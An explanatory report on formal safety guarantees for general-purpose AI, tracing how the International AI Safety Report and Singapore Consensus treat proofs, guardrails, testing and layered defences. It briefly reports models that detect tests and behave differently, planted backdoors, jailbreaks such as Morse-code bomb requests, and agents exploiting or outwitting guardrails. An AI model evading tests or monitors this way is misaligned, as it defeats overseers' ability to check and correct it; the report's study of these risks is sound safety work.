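# Formal guarantees in the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus

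## The two documents and what a formal guarantee is

This reference report examines whether the scientists who write the leading international summaries of AI safety research think anyone can prove an AI system safe. It covers two series of documents. The International AI Safety Report (the Report) collects the evidence on what AI can do, what harm it might cause and how people can reduce that harm. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (the Consensus) lists the research that its contributors think the field most needs. Both deal with general-purpose AI, which can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide range of tasks. Examples include chatbots and agents that write software or operate a computer for someone.

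### The International AI Safety Report

The Report began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement from the last day of the summit, records the countries' agreement to support a report on the most capable AI models of the day. Britain, as host, commissioned the computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio to chair it. His team was to summarise existing research rather than do new research, and to point out where more work was needed. Under the statement, the report was expected to inform policy but could not make policy recommendations.

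The drafting rules followed on 1 February 2024. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gives the objective as a shared, science-based and up-to-date understanding of the safety of advanced AI. The writers should work towards this by synthesizing the scientific literature through an open and publicly known process. A UK government press release announcing the rules names the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, as one of the models.

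*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how its drafts are written and reviewed. A team of more than 30 people writes the text, and outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to senior researchers, reviewers from industry and civil society, and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The writers, led by Bengio, consider all the comments and adopt those they find appropriate. They have full discretion over the content, so a panel member can object to a sentence but cannot remove it.

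The UK runs the secretariat with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says the UK will keep providing a secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term home. Two shorter updates appeared between the full editions of 2025 and 2026 because, according to Bengio (2025) in the First Key Update to *International AI Safety Report 2025*, AI changes too fast for a yearly publication to keep up.

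The 2026 Report also has a narrower scope than the 2025 edition. It covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leaves out earlier subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright. A topic can therefore get less space or disappear between editions even if no expert has changed their mind about it.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore brought researchers together on 26 April 2025 and again on 18 and 19 May 2026, and each conference led to an edition of the Consensus. The organisers' page, the Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, says the aim is to show substantial agreement on which areas of technical safety research are important. It also calls the text a living document, open to comment from researchers anywhere.

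A planning committee of eight scientists prepared a consultation draft for the first edition of the *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), drawing on the Report and about a dozen research agendas by AI companies, public bodies and academics. The draft went to everyone who attended the conference and was revised several times in response to written and in-person comments, with the aim of keeping to points of broad agreement.

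The second edition followed much the same procedure. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call it a scientific consensus on technical research priorities, "not a policy document", although it opens with a note that sorts the priorities by policy area. They also describe it as a complement to the Report that emphasizes the research agenda.

That difference in purpose affects how to read what each document says about proofs. The Report's assessment of a method is a judgement on the evidence so far. Inclusion in the Consensus means that the contributors think a method deserves more research, which can be true even if it does not work yet.

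The editions, in order:

- May 2024: the interim report, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), in time for the AI summit in Seoul.
- 29 January 2025: the 2025 Report, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition. Its writing period had ended on 5 December 2024.
- 26 April 2025: the conference behind the 2025 Consensus.
- October 2025: the First Key Update, on capabilities and risks.
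- November 2025: the Second Key Update, on technical safeguards and risk management.
- 3 February 2026: the 2026 Report. The exact day comes from PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).
- July 2026: the 2026 Consensus, two months after the second conference.

### What counts as a guarantee

A proof about a system needs a precise statement of how the system should behave, which engineers call the specification. "The assistant is helpful" is too vague to be a specification. "The program never writes to a file outside this folder" comes close, once somebody has defined what counts as writing and which folder is meant.

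Song and colleagues distinguish validation from verification in their glossary. Validation means making sure that the specification and the finished system meet people's needs ("did I build the right system?"). Verification means giving reasons to believe that the system meets the specification ("did I build the system right?"). These reasons can take many forms, including qualitative ones. Formal verification is the strictest kind and requires a mathematical proof that the system meets its specification under stated assumptions. A computer usually checks the proof step by step.

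A formal guarantee is the conclusion of such a proof. It may be absolute (the program never writes outside the folder) or a proved limit on a probability (the program does so in at most one run in a million). Either way, it depends on the proof's assumptions. A proof about the program's source code typically assumes that the compiler translates the code correctly and that the processor carries out instructions as its manual describes. If the processor has a flaw, the program may write outside the folder even though the proof is valid.

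A formal guarantee is narrower than what people usually mean by "guarantee." When a separate United Nations panel on AI published its preliminary report in July 2026, Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that science currently cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as capabilities increase (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). Nobody has written out "catastrophic harm" as a specification that a proof could start from, and a large part of the dispute is whether anybody could.

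A quantitative safety guarantee partly matches the ordinary meaning of "guarantee". It is a justified upper limit on the probability of a stated harm, such as "less than one chance in a million per year that this system disables the power grid it manages". Song and colleagues compare the idea to safety standards for jet engines and nuclear reactors. Mathematical proof is one way to justify the limit, but the proof needs a mathematical description of the grid as well as of the AI system. An error in the description of the grid can invalidate the limit even if the proof is correct.

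A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. Developers can support it with test results, monitoring plans and facts about their own organisation. They can also include a proof, but a safety case does not depend on one.

Defence in depth means layering several imperfect safeguards so that one may catch what another misses. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the Second Key Update to *International AI Safety Report 2025*, illustrate it with slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. Their layers are, in order, training that limits undesired behaviour, filters on what users can get out of the model, monitoring after release, and society's ability to absorb harm and recover.

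How much protection the layers add depends on whether they miss the same attacks. Suppose each of three layers misses one attack in ten. If the misses are independent, one attack in a thousand gets through all three, but if all three miss the same attacks, one in ten still gets through.

### A small proof, and what testing gives instead

Consider a classifier, which is a program that reads an input and returns a label. Pick one input, x, and a small distance, ε. The target is this statement:

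*For every input within distance ε of x, the classifier gives the same answer as for x.*

In symbols, where f is the classifier, f(x′) = f(x) for all x′ such that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. For an image classifier, this means that small changes in pixel brightness never change the label. There are too many cases to check one at a time. A small grey image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixels, and if each can stay the same or move one brightness level up or down, there are 3 to the power 784 possible images, roughly a 1 followed by 374 zeros.

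A proof covers every input in a range at once by working out the worst case. For example, a toy classifier reads three numbers, a, b and c, computes the score 2a − b + 0.5c, and answers "yes" if the score is above zero. At x = (1, 0.5, 1) the score is 2, so the answer is "yes". If each number can change by at most ε, the worst case lowers a and c by ε and raises b by ε, which reduces the score by (2 + 1 + 0.5)ε, or 3.5ε. For ε = 0.5 the score drops by at most 1.75, to 0.25, so the answer is "yes" for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range. For ε = 0.6 the score can drop by 2.1, and the answer is no longer always "yes", because the input (0.4, 1.1, 0.4) scores −0.1 and gets a "no".

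A neural network chains together many sums like this one, with other operations in between. This makes the worst case much harder to find, but the statement to prove has the same form.

The proof does not establish that "yes" is the right answer at x, and if the classifier is wrong there, the proof shows that it is wrong throughout the neighbourhood. The proof also does not cover inputs further than ε from x, including some that a person would call nearly identical, such as the same photograph shifted sideways by a few pixels. The calculation uses exact arithmetic, but computers round, so a careful proof has to allow for rounding or list exact arithmetic among its assumptions.

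Testing, by contrast, gives an upper limit on the failure rate at some level of confidence. Suppose somebody draws 10,000 inputs independently from some source, runs the classifier on each, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate on that source is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^10,000. This equals 0.05 when p is about 0.0003, so with 95% confidence the failure rate is at most about 3 in 10,000. In general, after n tests with no failures, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

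That is good enough for many purposes, but a service that handles a million requests a day could still fail 300 times daily. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million clean tests, and one in a billion would take about three billion. This is one reason people who worry about rare disasters find proof attractive.

The other reason is that the limit of 3 in 10,000 applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. People trying to misuse a system instead search for inputs that make it fail. Song and colleagues mention an AI system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a flaw that researchers discovered only after the system's release. A very large test of ordinary requests could easily have contained no Morse code.

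In the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues note that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, so tests may not represent how the newest models behave in real use. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, more tests of the same kind only give a more precise estimate of how it behaves in tests.

Within its range, a proof of the statement about ε covers the inputs an attacker would pick, whether or not the system can tell that someone is watching. Outside that range, or if an assumption is false, the proof gives no assurance, not even the rough statistical assurance of a clean test run.

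### Four positions

Much of the disagreement about guarantees is about how much weight to give that last trade. Some researchers hold that guarantees are the standard to aim for. They argue that a technology that could do very great harm should come with the kind of assurance society expects of a nuclear reactor, and that research should focus on approaches that might provide it. The most developed version of this view is the guaranteed safe AI programme, which would combine a mathematical model of the world, a specification and a verifier that produces proofs.

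Another position is that, because no such guarantee exists for the most capable AI systems and companies are deploying them anyway, it is sensible to layer defences and keep improving them. Someone can hold this view and still hope for proofs later. It is also compatible with a third view, which treats guarantees as one research priority among many, worth some money and attention alongside better testing, monitoring and the study of models' internal workings. The Consensus is easily read as supporting this third view because it is a list of priorities.

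The sceptical position, that proofs cannot cover the harms that matter, is harder to combine with the first. On this view, one can prove that a label stays the same when the input changes by at most ε, or that a program stays within its folder. But deception, persuasion and help with building a weapon depend on what people do with an AI system's output, and no one knows how to specify that formally. More computing power or better proof software would not remove this objection, because neither would supply the missing specification. Even a supporter of guarantees can separately doubt that proof methods will ever work on models as large as those now in use.

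## The case for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for guarantees as the standard to aim for. Bengio, who chairs the Report, is one of the paper's 17 authors. He and three of his co-authors write that they learned at the Bletchley summit, where the Report began, how similar their research plans were. The 2025 Singapore Consensus cites the paper.

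### From tests to guarantees

The argument starts from the limits of testing. Tests cover only a sample of a system's behaviour, so evaluators may miss serious failures. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release. In the extreme case, someone could plant a hidden behaviour in a model, and finding it without knowing the trigger would be as hard as breaking a good cipher.

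Conditions can also change after the test. A self-driving car may cover a million miles without its test driver intervening, but other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. The failure rate measured in the test would then no longer apply. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to make this problem worse, because its use will create situations that nobody has encountered before.

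Makers of aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices must pass strict safety certification. The paper argues that AI systems may soon be at least as safety-critical as a power plant, so their developers should have to meet standards at least as strict. If developers must quantify risk, society can set in advance the yearly frequency of accidents it will tolerate at each size. The paper uses bridges as a historical example. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

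The bridge figures are good evidence for having a theory but weaker evidence for needing proofs, because engineers made bridges safer by learning how loads and materials behave, without machine-checked proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues accept a safety case built on tests, theory or both, and they list ways to get more out of testing, such as combining detectors whose misses are independent. But every such method rests on fairly strong assumptions, such as that the system will meet inputs like those in the tests. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore expect that developers will need an explicit model of the world for the most capable systems.

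### World model, specification and verifier

One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification is that it refuses any sequence that someone could use to produce a pathogen or a toxic chemical. Whether a sequence is dangerous depends on what the resulting molecule does in a body, so the guarantee needs a world model, here a description of how molecular structure relates to disease. Without a world model, a proof can't cover outcomes and can only relate outputs to inputs, for example by showing that the machine refuses every sequence on a list. The verifier has to show that, according to the world model, the risk from each sequence the machine accepts stays below a set limit.

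The paper grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The three scales are separate, so a 4 in one column does not correspond to a 4 in another.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
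| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, checked against human-made ones | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Proved to be a sound simplification of physical laws | Logic, with neural networks standing for some human concepts | Automated search for failures, using outputs only |
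| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, each audited by humans | The same search, also using the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | A method that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, plus a known limit on what remains unchecked at any time |
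| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A verifier at level 6 or 7 would eventually cover everything, but if it is stopped after a month, nobody can tell how much it has missed. Designers can mix levels of world model within a single system, for example by describing its sensors very rigorously and its users much more loosely.

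People are especially hard to model. An accurate model of human behaviour would itself be an AI of roughly human generality, and probably no one could read it. The paper instead proposes a world model that lists a set of things each person might do, and the verifier must show that the specification holds for all of them. The set has to be wide enough to include what people really do, but narrow enough that the AI can still be useful without breaking the specification.

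An appendix states the framework mathematically. The AI system is a policy π, which gives probabilities for the system's next action based on everything it has observed and done so far. Given a state of the world and an action, the world model m gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range.

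For the DNA machine, let ψ(π, m) be the highest probability, over everything m allows, that the machine makes a pathogen within a year. A finished guarantee would be the statement that ψ(π, m) ≤ 0.000001, with a certificate that others can check. Even a regulator who distrusts the developer could check the certificate and argue in public about whether m is accurate or the limit low enough. Dalrymple and colleagues see the same advantage for agreements between rival states, and compare it to the checks that made some nuclear treaties possible.

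The guarantee still depends on the accuracy of the world model, m. A footnote gives a simple way to allow for errors in the model. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but about 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The paper also recommends monitoring the system in use for signs that the world model is wrong, with a backup that can take over, because some systems, such as the controller of a moving car, can't safely be just switched off.

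Proofs about software have always needed a great deal of specialist labour, but proponents argue that AI can do most of it. They propose training a system only on mathematics and computer science and letting it interact only with a proof checker, so that it learns little about the outside world and has few means of affecting it. Once good specifications and proof tools exist, checking each new AI system should cost much less than repeating thorough testing, which would reduce the temptation to cut corners.

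*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that exact Bayesian learning of world models usually takes too much computation. It also acknowledges that there is no agreed way to formalise "never gives harmful advice", and that a measurable stand-in for harm may stop tracking real harm once a capable system optimises for it. As a starting point, the paper counts an event as harmful if it causes an outcome worse than some default and an alternative event would have led to a better one. The paper says its framework may not be the only route to a guarantee, and it recommends funding cheaper methods alongside it and layering defences in the meantime.

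Work on the components continues in other papers. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), another position paper, proposes agents that improve a predictive model as they act and build a symbolic summary of that model for a verifier to analyse. It cites earlier successes in learning world models with measurable error, but the combined system remains a proposal.

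### Proof as the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make the stronger claim that proof is the only path to artificial general intelligence (AGI) that people can be certain of controlling. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) says the proof should show that harm is impossible under the laws of physics, because merely trying to prevent it is not enough against a superintelligent opponent.

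Their central argument uses Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They reason that because computers have finitely many states, if a safety property has no proof, there is some way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful AGI might find that way, and a malicious one would use it.

This is not enough to establish the thesis. If no proof exists, the property fails in some situation consistent with the axioms. But if the axioms describe the hardware only loosely, the real machine may never be able to reach that situation. A proof may also exist without anyone having found it, because the theorem puts no limit on how long the search takes. So a system without a known proof could still be safe. Tegmark and Omohundro's better reply is that people would have no reliable way of knowing it was safe, because a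 capable adversary can manufacture evidence and manipulate beliefs, though it cannot prove a false theorem.

Their design relies on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. An untrusted AI may write both a program and the proof that the program meets its specification, as long as it does not write the checker. One existing checker, for the Metamath system, is about 300 lines of code. Specially built hardware would run only programs that come with such a proof, known as proof-carrying code, and similar controls would govern drones, DNA synthesisers and chip factories. A terrorist group trying to make a virus would then face a separate barrier at each stage: the design software, the data centre, the synthesis machine and the drones.

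The plan mostly removes neural networks from the deployed system. Networks would discover useful algorithms, and either they would write these out as ordinary code or other AI tools would extract them from the networks' internals. The proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues instead allows the core AI to remain unreadable, as long as the verifier can establish that its outputs meet the specification.

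In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledged that no fully automatic system for verifying code was yet powerful enough for their plan, and that the theory of provably compliant hardware still had to be developed. They also worried that an AI might need to reach AGI level before it could turn its own knowledge into code, which could be too late. They had no formal specification for requirements such as "don't harm humans", and they suggested starting with computer security, where specifications are easier to write.

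Tegmark (2025), in a later talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, reports that success rates for automatic code verification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. AI generated verified code successfully 82% of the time in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. His team is applying the approach to the messaging app Signal. Tegmark conjectures that people will be able to extract a larger share of what networks know as the networks become more intelligent, which would ease the worry about timing. The success rates do not test that conjecture, and they concern software, whose requirements are much easier to write down than a ban on harming people.

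### An AI that blocks risky actions

Bengio's own proposal applies the check when an AI is about to act. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts events without pursuing goals. They argue that an AI is a dangerous agent only if it has intelligence, means of affecting the world, and goals. They would keep the intelligence, limit the outputs to probabilities, and design the training so that goals do not form. The system would use a world model to generate theories that explain the data, and an inference machine to answer questions using those theories.

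The Scientist AI can serve as a guardrail. When an agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action causes harm, and the system blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. The plan is to adapt an existing frontier model for this job in the short term and, in the longer term, to train a new system from scratch, which is meant to give stronger guarantees.

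The mathematics comes from an earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, in which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask how to limit the risk of an action when nobody knows which theory of the world is true. They assume that one of the theories under consideration is correct. Following the majority of theories could mean ignoring the correct one. Following whichever theory predicts the most harm is safe, but it allows any absurd theory to block an action. They propose following the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

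To make this precise, give each theory a weight, its probability given the data so far, and rank the theories from heaviest to lightest. A theory counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. Let δ be the chance of failure that one is willing to accept. The bound is then:

*If α is less than δ times the weight the true theory had before any data, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for every proposed action, the true probability of harm is at most the highest probability given by any plausible theory.*

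The bound assumes that the true theory is on the list and started with some weight above zero, that the list is countable, and that the weights are exact. It does not assume that observations are independent. If they are, and no two theories are equivalent, the limit can instead be the harm probability of the theory with the largest product of weight and harm probability. This simpler rule is valid once there is enough data, but the theorem does not specify how much.

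Suppose three theories have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and give an action harm probabilities of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.4. The weighted average is 0.0007 + 0.002 + 0.04, or 0.0427, so a guardrail that compares the average with a threshold of 0.05 allows the action. With α = 0.1, all three theories count as plausible, the highest harm probability is 0.4, and the guardrail blocks the action. The simpler rule blocks it too, because the third theory has the largest product of weight and harm probability, 0.1 × 0.4.

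The choice of α matters a lot. At α = 0.15, the most pessimistic theory no longer counts, the highest remaining figure is 0.01, and the rule is less cautious than the plain average. But at a very low α, a theory that the data have almost ruled out can still block an action, and a strong guarantee can require an α that low. If the three theories started with equal weights, α = 0.1 gives a guarantee that holds with probability just under 70%, and a 95% guarantee needs α below about 0.017. With 1,024 theories of equal starting weight, a 95% guarantee needs α below about 0.00005.

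The paper's experiment shows this trade-off. An agent chose repeatedly among ten options with unknown rewards, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward was too high. The agent had 1,024 candidate descriptions of the rewards, few enough to compute the weight of each. Over 10,000 games for each setting, guardrails with α near 0 rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With α near 1, they rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. In between, they did about as well as the plain average, which has no guarantee, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse, so the guarantee brought no clear practical advantage in this small test.

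Bengio and colleagues end the 2024 paper with six open problems. They do not know how to limit overcaution, how to compute the weights efficiently for realistic theories, or how to find the most pessimistic plausible theory quickly enough. They want bounds that work with partial theories of the world, because complete ones are too large to handle. They also need a way to assign a probability to harm described in ordinary language. Finally, a neural network will only approximate the weights, and an agent might learn to find the errors.

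The guardrail also has to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent could outwit it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) questions why anyone with a trustworthy AI that capable would use the untrusted one at all. Bengio and colleagues partly answer this in their own 2025 paper, where they propose the guardrail for a world in which companies build agents despite the risks. That explains why someone might want a guardrail, but a company would still have to pay for a second system about as capable as its agent.

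The newest paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), addresses the problem of approximation by asking how likely training is to produce a predictor whose errors happen to let a harmful plan through. Its guardrail blocks an answer if giving it, rather than withholding it, raises the log-odds of harm by too much. The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm. This makes the guardrail sensitive to rare harms. An answer that raises the probability of harm from 0.001 to 0.002 adds about 0.69 to the log-odds, while one that raises it from 0.40 to 0.41 adds only about 0.04.

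To get a bound, they sort all the predictors that training might produce into bands by how well they fit the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, and C the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share of a band. Under the theorem, the probability of having a dangerous predictor is at most C × R at every step of training. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

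The proof takes a few lines, and nearly all the difficulty is in arguing that C and R are small. R should be small because a dangerous predictor has to underestimate harm on many questions in a coordinated way, which few random predictors would do. C should be small because training uses a fixed dataset and never rewards a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Both arguments are plausible, but the theorem assumes that C is finite.

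The result covers only a predictor that is dangerous in this coordinated way. Bengio and colleagues exclude errors caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, hostile inputs, and the safety of any agent built around the predictor. They measure danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data, so the bound could miss a hazard that the data do not reveal. They also leave designers to define which event counts as harm. They write that a definition that could withstand a system optimising against it would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. Their scheme can work with a less perfect definition because it is used only in the guardrail and the safety analysis, not in training the predictor.

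## The interim report of May 2024: no guarantees exist, so layer defences

The interim report came out on 17 May 2024, according to the publication page of the UK government (2024). Bengio's team had about six months to write it. The writers return to the subject of guarantees more than a dozen times between the executive summary and the conclusion. With one partial exception, on privacy, their finding is that nobody could yet give a guarantee for general-purpose AI. The main passages, in the order of the text:

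| Place | What the writers state |
|---|---|
| Executive summary | Testing a model on sample inputs gives no "quantitative safety guarantees"; no known method gives "strong assurances or guarantees" against harm |
| Chapter 3, on assessing AI | Current approaches cannot give strong assurances against large-scale harm; interpretations of a model's inner workings cannot support formal guarantees |
| 4.4.1, technical risk factors | Computer scientists cannot guarantee that "System X will not do Y"; some researchers believe provably safe systems are possible |
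| Opening of chapter 5, on technical methods | Many methods reduce risk, but none can prove that systems are safe |
| 5.1, risk management | No single method gives "full or partial guarantees", so layering is a practical strategy; it is unclear how anyone could obtain quantitative guarantees |
| 5.2, training | Researchers are exploring systems that are safe by design or provably safe; practically useful proofs are not yet possible |
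| 5.5, privacy | Strong privacy guarantees may be attainable in some sensitive domains |
| Conclusion | No existing technique gives quantitative guarantees |

These statements differ in strength. Denying that a method gives strong assurances is a stronger claim than denying that it gives quantitative guarantees, because an assurance can be strong without including a number. Section 5.1 has the strongest wording, which rules out even partial guarantees, and the conclusion has the mildest.

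The interim report doesn't define a partial guarantee. If the term covers a proof about a single kind of harm, the report's section on privacy comes close to a counterexample. It says developers might attain strong privacy guarantees for medical or financial data by starting with a model trained on public internet data and then adapting it, though companies had rarely done this in production.

### No guarantee in 2024

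Section 4.4.1 gives the reasons. People use general-purpose AI for open-ended conversation and for writing code, so developers can't test every use. Users can also "jailbreak" a model, or get round its safeguards so that it complies with a harmful request. Some researchers had called for measures that rule out all overtly harmful behaviour in all situations. The interim report finds that developers could not rule out even one specific harmful behaviour in foreseeable situations.

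The evidence for this is strong, and it indicates that better verification software alone would not have produced a guarantee. A single successful jailbreak makes the statement "this model never explains how to build a bomb" false, and a false statement has no valid proof. Developers would first have needed to make the statement true, by using different models or different systems around them.

The sentence about System X is too broad as worded, though, because a guarantee is fairly easy for some choices of Y. For example, a chatbot with no network connection cannot send an email, whatever its model outputs. The interim report distinguishes a model, such as GPT-4, from the system built around it, such as the ChatGPT app, and engineers can restrict the system even if the model is unpredictable.

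The writers cite *GoEX* (2024) by Patil, Zhang and colleagues for the sentence, and that paper is about restrictions of this kind. It describes software that carries out a language model's actions, lets a person undo them afterwards and confines the damage they can do. The person can then be confident that the risk is limited without checking each action beforehand. An engineering design is weak support for a claim about what computer scientists in general cannot do. *GoEX* fits much better in section 5.3.4, on limiting the ways a risky system can directly affect people or objects, where the writers cite it again.

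The interim report cites *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), by Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, for the claim that nobody had achieved quantitative guarantees for state-of-the-art models. The paper identifies 18 challenges, from the scientific understanding of language models to their place in society, and poses more than 200 research questions. The citation is reasonable support for the claim, because a review this broad would probably have mentioned a working guarantee.

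No member of the Expert Advisory Panel recorded a disagreement with the finding. Members could have differing views printed at the end of the report, and Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland had two printed. One called the general tone excessively negative, and the other asked for more on AI's effects on society and on human rights assessments. The lack of an objection about guarantees is only mild evidence of agreement, because the writers and senior advisers did not have the same option.

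### Whether anyone could obtain one

The interim report separately says, in section 5.1.2, that nobody yet knew how to obtain a quantitative guarantee. This follows a comparison with nuclear power. Some regulators require reactor operators to estimate the chance of certain accidents and keep it below a limit, which is one in a million for a release of radioactive material beyond the plant. According to the report, a key advantage of this arrangement is that a publicly accountable body decides how much risk is acceptable, in terms that outside experts can follow.

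They doubt that it transfers easily to general-purpose AI. Methods for estimating AI risk were very new, and some harms, such as bias and misinformation, may not be quantifiable. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, shows whether a model can produce a harmful output but not how often it will do so in real use. People may also disagree about whom a system should be safe for. Elsewhere the writers compare scientists' understanding of general-purpose AI to that of brains or cells rather than aeroplanes or power plants. They also doubt that anyone can specify human values precisely enough to train a system on them.

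None of this means that guarantees are impossible, and the interim report doesn't claim that it does. When it discusses safety guarantees, it usually adds "current", "existing" or "yet". By contrast, it says that perfect defences against removing watermarks, the hidden marks that identify AI-generated content, are probably impossible. It also says that a risk estimate too uncertain to rely on can still be worth making, because it forces people to state their assumptions.

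### Work towards guarantees

Bengio's team discusses research on guarantees in section 5.2 as one of several approaches to training more trustworthy models. According to section 5.2.1.2, guarantees are attractive because mathematical bounds may hold even outside the domain in which developers trained and tested a system, which the usual method of trial and error cannot assure. But if developers learned their model of the world from the same data as the AI system, that model and the system may both fail in the same unfamiliar situations.

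Section 5.2.3 applies the idea to attacks. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers construct inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it to handle them properly. They generally need an example of a failure before they can fix it, and there are far too many possible inputs to search. A vocabulary of only 10,000 words allows 10^80 sequences of 20 words. According to the interim report, a proof of robustness could in theory cover every attack, but not with the models and methods of the time.

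Another idea, in section 5.2.5, is to have a network generate explanations that people can read and verify, instead of trying to interpret its internal computations. This would avoid a difficulty that comes up several times in the interim report. Interpretations of a network's internals can be misleading, and researchers had thorough accounts only of very small networks doing very simple tasks.

However, the interim report observes in section 5.3.3 that a language model's explanations of its own decisions also tend to be misleading. A useful explanation would have to be checkable without trusting the network that wrote it, as a mathematical proof is. Nobody knew how to produce such explanations efficiently.

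The interim report also mentions theoretical proposals for overseeing AI that surpasses human experts. Under certain assumptions, these would give stronger assurances than existing methods, but the published research was highly preliminary.

The references behind the interim report's passages on provable safety are thin. The report cites *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* by Dalrymple and colleagues five times, for the general idea, robustness proofs and verifiable explanations. This position paper came out the same month, and its authors include Bengio and two of the report's senior advisers. It is good evidence that a research programme existed, but as a proposal it can't show that the programme was succeeding.

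The interim report uses "safe by design" in two senses. In sections 4.4.1 and 5.2, it refers to systems whose construction would give a proved or quantified level of safety. In section 5.1.2, "Safety by Design" means centring a product's design on the safety of its users, for example by restricting access to the model or limiting the length of conversations. A developer could verify that every chat ends after 20 messages, but this would not put a bound on the harm those messages might do.

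### From missing guarantees to layers

Chapter 5 advises developers to use defence in depth, layering several methods because no single one can give a guarantee. Section 5.1.2 specifies "multiple independent and overlapping layers". The examples in section 5.3.4 include software that removes attack patterns from inputs, filters that block harmful outputs, and a person who can override the system.

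This is sensible advice. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) also argues that layers are better than relying on one technique, because no technique guarantees enough safety by itself.

Even a developer with a formal guarantee would still want layered defences, because the proof could rest on a false assumption. Nuclear plants similarly have both numerical risk limits and emergency systems.

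Developers without guarantees have other options, such as restricting a system to a narrow use or not releasing it. The interim report recommends narrow uses as a way to reduce risk. Whether a company should hold back a release is closer to a policy question, and the report could not make policy recommendations. Its advice is therefore best read as meant for companies that will deploy their systems anyway, and it does not establish that the remaining risk is acceptable.

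### How much three layers stop

As noted earlier, three layers that each stop 90% of attacks let through only 1 in 1,000 if their misses are independent.

Now suppose that 5% of attacks defeat all three layers, perhaps because they are in a language that none of the layers handles well. The layers deal with the other 95% independently, as before. The share that gets through is then:

*0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095*

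That is about 5.1%, or roughly 50 times as many attacks as if the layers were fully independent. A fourth layer with the same weakness would lower the figure only to about 5.01%, and adding more such layers could never bring it below 5%.

Each layer in this example misses 14.5% of all attacks, but this makes little difference to the comparison. If each layer stops exactly 90% of all attacks, with the shared 5% among its misses, about 5.01% still get through.

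To find out how many attacks get past all the layers, someone has to test the layers together. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks could together let through anything between none and 10%, depending on how much their misses overlap. By the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 test attacks with no successes to show, with 95% confidence, that no more than 1 in 1,000 gets past all the layers.

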